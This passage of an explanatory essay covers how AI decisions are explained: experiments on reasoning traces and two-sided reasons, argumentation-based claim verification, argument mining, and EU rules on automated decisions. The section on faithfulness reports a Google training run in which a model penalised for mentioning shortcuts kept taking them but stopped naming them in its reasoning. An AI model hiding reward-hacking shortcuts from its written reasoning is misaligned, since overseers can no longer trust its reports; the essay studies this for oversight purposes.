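Reasons on both sides worked best for people who might have solved the problem with more time, perhaps because they knew enough to follow up an objection. For people who could not solve it, the full trace led to the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust, while one-sided reasons hardly reduced false trust. Palod and colleagues still recommend giving this group reasons on both sides. People who said they knew the solution were most accurate without any explanation. These figures are the least reliable because there were probably few such cases, as the researchers had looked for participants who would not know the answers.

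Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes 83.0% of the time for the one-sided reasons, which came from a model that had played no part in reaching the answer, and 56.5% of the time for the trace, which R1 produced on the way to its answer.

People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (66.7% versus 55.8%). The unhelpful traces accompanied wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so being confused by a trace was a useful warning that the answer might be wrong.

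### Why objections might help more than extra steps

One of the problems in the experiment asks for the value of

∫ x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) dx, from −π/2 to π/2.

R1's answer, π²/4 − 2, is correct. Its trace contains a rule about symmetry, a doubt about whether the rule always holds, a derivation of the rule, and then two integrations by parts. A reader who uses the trace to check the answer has to follow all of it.

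The reasons against the answer include a point that is much easier to check and that shows readers where a mistake would change the answer. If the integral of x sin x from 0 to π/2 were −1 instead of 1, the answer would be π²/4 + 2, which is another of the options. Readers can rule this out without integrating, because x sin x is never negative between 0 and π/2.

Objections may also make readers less impressed by fluent writing. Palod and colleagues suggest that traces persuade people because they resemble an expert working through a problem, and that one-sided explanations persuade because training rewards models for text that satisfies users. Readers who have just seen a fluent argument against an answer have less reason to treat fluent support for it as proof.

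The quality of the objections must matter, though. DeepSeek V3 had to supply them for right answers as well as wrong ones, and its objections about the integral are mostly hypothetical, for example that somebody might forget a factor of one half. People who saw reasons on both sides accepted 57.3% of the answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, so the objections did not simply make them suspicious of everything. They also chose slightly better. Researchers could test the explanation further by comparing specific objections with vague ones of the same length.

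The best kind of explanation also depends on how often the model is wrong. Palod and colleagues set the error rate at one half, because people who trust a nearly perfect model are seldom mistaken. If 95% of the answers were right and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, about 74% of their judgments would be correct with the full trace and 67% with reasons on both sides. The second figure is lower because readers of the two-sided reasons rejected more right answers. Someone who accepted every answer would be correct 95% of the time but would catch no errors. Objections are therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer would be much worse than rechecking a right one.

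### What written reasoning can leave out

An argumentation system's derivation justifies its claim, but a language model's reasoning trace doesn't justify its answer in this way. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which the correctness of the trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer, so a model can reach a right answer after faulty steps or a wrong answer after plausible ones.

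Faithfulness matters more when someone reads the trace to find out what the model did than when they read it for a mathematical proof, which they can check directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to earn a high score in training without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

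*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives more detail. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

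An overseer who read only the traces would have thought shortcuts were becoming rarer. Reading more carefully would not have helped, because the relevant words were missing. Google's researchers could detect the change because they also examined the solutions. Even at the start of the run, about one shortcut in nine was missing from the traces. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

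Some models may put less of their reasoning into words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps. If the report is correct, even an accurate trace would omit part of the model's reasoning.

### Letting a formal method calculate the verdict

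Designers can also have a language model propose the arguments and a formal method calculate the verdict. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built a system of this kind to judge whether claims are true. It works in three stages:

1. The model writes an argument for the claim and an argument against it. In a larger version, it also writes an argument for and against each of these two.
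2. The model gives each argument a score from 0 to 1. The claim itself also receives a starting score, which is either a neutral 0.5 or another number from the model.
3. A fixed formula combines the scores into a final strength for the claim. The system labels the claim true if this strength is above 0.5.

Unlike Dung's standards, which accept or reject arguments outright, the formula gives them degrees of strength. Let v be the claim's starting score, s the strength of its support and a the strength of the attack on it. The final strength is

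- v + (1 − v)(s − a) if the support is at least as strong as the attack
- v − v(a − s) if the attack is stronger.

If there are several supporting arguments, the formula first combines their strengths. Two supporters with strengths p and q have a joint strength of 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), so two arguments of strength 0.5 count as one of strength 0.75. The formula combines attackers the same way.

### Kepler's works in Spain

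One of Freedman and colleagues' examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model Mixtral labelled it false both when asked directly and when asked to reason step by step. In the argumentation system, Mixtral wrote a supporting argument, which opens with the statement that Kepler's works were once controversial, and scored it 0.85. The attacking argument, which opens with a disclaimer about lacking access to precise historical records, scored 0.70. The claim's final strength was 0.75, so the system labelled it true.

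A reader can easily see that both arguments are weak, because a controversial book isn't necessarily banned and a lack of records is no evidence against a ban. Suppose the reader lowers the supporting argument's score to 0.60. With a neutral starting score of 0.5, the claim's strength would fall to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.45, and the verdict would change to false.

But the claim can't have started at 0.5, because the original scores would then have raised it only to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. A final score of 0.75 requires a starting score of about 0.71, which the example doesn't show. The model had therefore already scored the claim above neutral, and the arguments added only about 0.04. With this starting score, the reader's correction would leave the claim at about 0.64, which still counts as true. To change the verdict, the reader would have to lower the supporting argument's score to about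 0.40 or dispute the starting score.

In Freedman and colleagues' tests, the system's accuracy depended on the starting score. GPT-4o was right about medical claims 74% of the time when every claim started at 0.5, and 83% when the model set the starting scores itself. With the same change, Mixtral improved from 72% to 81% on claims based on common misconceptions. With the model's own starting scores, the method performed about as well as step-by-step prompting, which reached 85% and 76% in the same tests. But the model sets those starting scores by rating each claim directly, with no argument to explain the rating.

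| Part of the system | What a person can check | What still rests on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether each one is true and relevant | Which arguments appear at all |
| Scores of the arguments | Whether one seems too high or too low | Why it received that number |
| Starting score of the claim | Whether it is neutral, if the system displays it | The number itself, when it is not neutral |
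| Calculation | Every step, with a pocket calculator | Nothing |

The arguments are short passages of text without a derivation. The model is also instructed to give each argument a single score for both how true it is and how well it supports or refutes the statement. A reader therefore can't tell from a low score whether the problem is a false premise or a bad inference, which ASPIC+ treats as targets for different attacks.

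### What a correction achieves

In another example, Mixtral wrongly labelled a claim false. A user noticed fallacious reasoning in the attacking argument and lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict to true. Freedman and colleagues prove that such corrections can't have the opposite of their intended effect, a guarantee that someone arguing with a chatbot doesn't have. For example, raising the score of an argument that favours the claim, or adding another such argument, can't lower the claim's strength.

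The proof doesn't ensure that every correction has an effect. If one supporting argument has a score of 1, further supporting arguments change nothing, because the joint strength is already at its maximum. Freedman and colleagues point to another formula that avoids this. The guarantee also doesn't protect against users' mistakes, since an unjustified change to a score moves the verdict as reliably as a justified one.

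The result can also look more precise than it is. Freedman and colleagues' illustration presents the final strength of the Kepler claim as "75% confidence", which a reader could easily take to mean that such claims are true three times out of four. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) uses a similar framework to manage descriptions of data, but refers to the strengths as comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities. It also stresses that the framework doesn't determine the starting scores, so an assessor has to supply them.

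Other projects get their arguments from different sources. *MArgE* (2025) combines several models' arguments about the same claim, which could add an objection that a single model would have left out. ArgEval, the system in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, uses written policy documents to build a general graph of arguments for each possible decision before it processes a particular case. A person can then compare the arguments with the policy, much as Gordon wanted lawyers to compare a program's rules with the statute. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) describes an interactive version of Freedman and colleagues' method.

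Freedman and colleagues planned to evaluate their system with people but had not yet done so. The system's output resembles the two-sided reasons in the false-trust experiment, with scores and a verdict added. The verdict could undo some of the benefit of two-sided reasons if readers look at the final number and skip the objection, so an experiment should compare the same arguments with and without the verdict.

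### Rebuilding an argument from a text

Language models can also turn human-written arguments into graphs. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts the premises from a text, finds the main conclusion, and works backwards to what supports or attacks it. The system can also add unstated premises and distinguish attacks on a statement from attacks on an inference. It produces a graph for people to inspect and does not calculate a verdict.

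In one example, a writer argues that a teacher will have to pass all the students because those who fail would leave and the college doesn't want to lose their fees. The system adds two unstated premises, that the board will act to prevent failures and that the teacher has to follow the board's orders. Stating the second is useful because a reader might reply that a teacher could refuse. But the system supplied this premise, so the reader also has to ask whether the writer would accept it.

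Some changes are harder to notice. The original text mistakenly has failure resulting in students "failing to drop out", and the system rewrites this as a statement that they would drop out. The correction is surely right, but it reverses the literal meaning of a premise, and someone who saw only the graph wouldn't know. The system also requires graphs without circles, so it merges two leftover statements into one if they support each other. This could remove the circularity from a circular argument and hide the main fault in its reasoning. A person checking the graph needs the original text beside it to catch such changes.

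### A verified result that people had to digest

Computer-checked proofs remove doubt about whether the steps are valid, but people may still not understand the result. The Jacobian conjecture, as Terence Tao states it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), was that a polynomial map from n complex numbers to n complex numbers has a polynomial inverse if a determinant formed from its derivatives is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample he had found with the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the three-variable map with the proof checker Isabelle, and versions for another checker, Lean, appeared on the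 day of the announcement. People can also verify it by calculating the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. These checks show that the conjecture is false, but they do not explain why such a map exists or how anyone might have thought of it. Tao observed that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, found simple properties that explain which products of variables appear in the formulas, but could not explain their coefficients.

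## European law on explaining automated decisions

In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union distinguished between a complete record and an explanation, in a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. Mathematicians could similarly check the Jacobian counterexample completely and still want an explanation of it.

### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in case C-203/22, concerns an Austrian customer identified as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract because an automated credit assessment had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The company behind the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

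CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. When a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person rests solely on automated processing, this article gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to supply this information. The company cited a trade secret, but a federal court ruled against it in October 2019. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then decided that CK had already received enough information, although the company had told her nothing new.

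CK took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data behind the factors in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
- a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the other items.

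The Vienna court believed that this was the minimum needed to verify the company's information. It asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR gave CK a right to verify the information, and what should happen if it contained trade secrets.

Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a score, and the phone operator had refused the contract. But in 2023 the Court had treated a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA as an automated decision in its own right. *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a note on the judgment, explains that the bank relied on the score so heavily that a low one almost always led to a refusal.

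### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, because its main purpose is to help her use her rights under Article 22 of the GDPR to give her point of view and contest the decision. She can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

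The Court compared the word "meaningful" across the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch word suggests usefulness and the Romanian one relevance, while the English and German words can refer to intelligibility as well as value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a company has to provide information that is both relevant and intelligible.

The Court then held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor "the detailed description of all the steps" would be concise and intelligible enough to meet the requirement. The company must describe the procedure so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used, however complicated the calculation is. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

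The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. "Equal weighting" may have described the score CK received, but that score was good and she was still turned down. If a different calculation led to the refusal, the company has to explain that calculation.

Proof steps can still be useful under the ruling. The Court objected to length and complexity, so a derivation of four short steps in plain words might qualify as an explanation, while a trace of several hundred steps would not. An auditor could use the expert's list to recalculate CK's score and find a mistake in it. Most customers could not do this, and they could not learn from the list which of their data mattered most.

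CK has to take a short explanation on trust. Another part of Article 15 gives her access to her data, so she can check that the company has her date of birth right. The Vienna court had also asked about a right to verify the explanation itself, but the Court's answer doesn't include one. A company could send a clear summary that left out the decisive factor, and the customer would have no way of knowing.

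### Trade secrets

A company can't withhold all information just because some of it is secret. If it believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because a member state can't decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

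This procedure partly makes up for the customer's inability to verify the explanation, since an authority or court that receives the formula can compare it with the explanation. It may need help to do so, as the Vienna court had to appoint an expert just to find out what the company should disclose.

According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access*, the Court confirmed in March 2026 that a company may refuse an access request whose sole purpose is to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR. The ruling should not affect customers who want to know why a company turned them down.

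### Three duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems whether or not they use personal data. Many of its duties concern high-risk systems, including those used for purposes listed in Annex III. These purposes include creditworthiness assessment, recruitment and law enforcement, as the law firm Cobalt notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. In the Act, the provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

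| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What they should receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output it can interpret, with instructions for use |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | The people who oversee the system | The means to understand, question, override and stop it |
| 86 | Deployer | The person affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

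In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the system's output, but only "where applicable".

Article 14, in the same Commission edition, lists five abilities that overseers should have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They should be able to:

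- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Neither article requires a derivation. A provider could meet the interpretation requirement in other ways, such as by listing the factors that most affected a score.

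Article 86, also cited from the Commission's edition, covers some decisions outside the GDPR right. It applies to decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a system's output, so it can apply when an employee makes the final choice after weighing the output with other evidence. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

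An argumentation system can fall under the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, lists technologies for the bodies that assess AI systems, with a separate entry for "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems".

### When the duties apply

The rules for Annex III systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them until it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, up to a final deadline. The European Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, applies Articles 13 and 14 from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

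Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. The general starting date remained 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), so the right to an explanation already exists formally. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. In slides on its original proposal, which the Council of the EU circulated in *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that Article 86 might already apply during the delay but would have no practical effect, because no system would yet count as high-risk. The final text postpones the same classification rules, so the reasoning still holds, and a customer who receives an automated refusal in December 2026 has to rely on the GDPR.

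If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act generally covers it only once its design changes significantly. The Parliament and Council explain that this exemption extends to new units of the same model. A credit company could therefore keep using an unchanged scoring system after December 2027 without complying with Articles 13 and 14. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole Act, including Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

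### One refusal and three explanations

Suppose a phone company uses an argumentation system that offers every applicant a contract unless it accepts an argument for refusal. Eva applies, and the system builds one such argument:

1. Eva has an unpaid electricity bill (premise).
2. The bill is 120 days overdue (premise).
3. So Eva is in arrears (from 1 and 2, because a bill more than 90 days overdue usually means arrears).
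4. Eva is a new customer (premise).
5. So the company should refuse her (from 3 and 4, because it usually refuses new customers in arrears).

The rule behind step 3 applies unless the customer has disputed the bill. The system searched a credit register and found no dispute.

Under the GDPR, Eva might receive this letter:

> We did not offer you a contract because you are a new customer and our records show an electricity bill that is 120 days overdue. We would have offered you one if you had paid the bill, if it had been no more than 90 days overdue, or if you had disputed it. We found no record of a dispute. If you have disputed the bill, or if anything here is wrong, please tell us and a member of staff will review the decision.

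The letter lists the data the system used and the changes that would have helped. It leaves out the intermediate conclusion about arrears and the order of the steps, which Eva doesn't need. She needs to know about the exception, because she knows better than the company whether she has disputed the bill.

The letter would mislead Eva if the system had a second argument for refusing her, such as a recent bankruptcy. The system therefore has to test each suggested change against all its arguments, including those left out of the letter.

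Under Articles 13 and 14, once they apply, the overseer, an employee who reviews refusals before they go out, would need more than the letter. A useful screen would show all five steps, the two rules and the result of the search: "No dispute found. Register last updated 20 days ago." The provider's instructions should warn that disputes can take a month to appear in the register, so that the employee can see that a recent dispute might be missing. The employee can then phone the electricity supplier, reverse the refusal, or stop the system if the register has failed altogether.

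The auditor might work for a data protection authority or advise a court. None of the three articles gives this person an explanation, but the GDPR gives supervisory authorities access to the information they need for their tasks. The amended AI Act also allows public bodies that protect fundamental rights to obtain documentation through the authorities that supervise the market. For Eva's case, the auditor should receive:

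- the exact rules in force on the day, and the reason for the 90-day limit
- the log of the case, including the search for a dispute
- tests of how often the register misses a dispute
- decisions on other applicants in the six months before and after, with the names removed.

The last item, adapted from the Austrian expert's idea, could let the auditor find out whether the company had offered contracts to other new customers with equally old bills. Tests of the register might show that it misses a third of all disputes. Eva's derivation could not reveal either problem, even though every step in it follows the rules.

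Eva could probably read her derivation too, because it is short. If a credit score used 200 factors, the auditor would still need the whole calculation, but for Eva it would be the kind of detailed description that the Court found insufficient.

### Whether explanations and overseers protect people

Critics doubt that human overseers will catch a system's mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the requirement that providers enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. They describe providers' and deployers' responsibilities for reducing this bias as asymmetric. In Eva's case, the provider can put a warning on the employee's screen, but the phone company decides how long the employee has for each refusal and whether managers disapprove of reversals, so an employee who knows about automation bias may still have no time to phone the electricity supplier.

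In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, one commentator complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". The false-trust experiment gives this concern some support, because people who read the model's full reasoning accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer.

A right to an explanation also depends on people using it, and few customers would pursue a case for more than five years over €10 a month. CK won in a federal court in October 2019 and was still waiting for her explanation when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

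The law partly addresses this concern because it does not make the overseer or the customer the only safeguard. Under Article 14, oversight is particularly important for risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements, including accuracy standards. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A customer also doesn't have to be good at logic to benefit from an explanation, since Eva, for example, only has to remember whether she disputed the bill.

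This reply works only for mistakes about Eva's own circumstances. She has no means of investigating whether the 90-day limit is unreasonable or the register is unreliable, and an employee who sees one case at a time may not notice these problems either, so auditors have to look for them. Auditors could also test the oversight itself by adding refusals with known mistakes to the employee's usual cases and counting how many the employee reverses. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, and this test would show whether they do.
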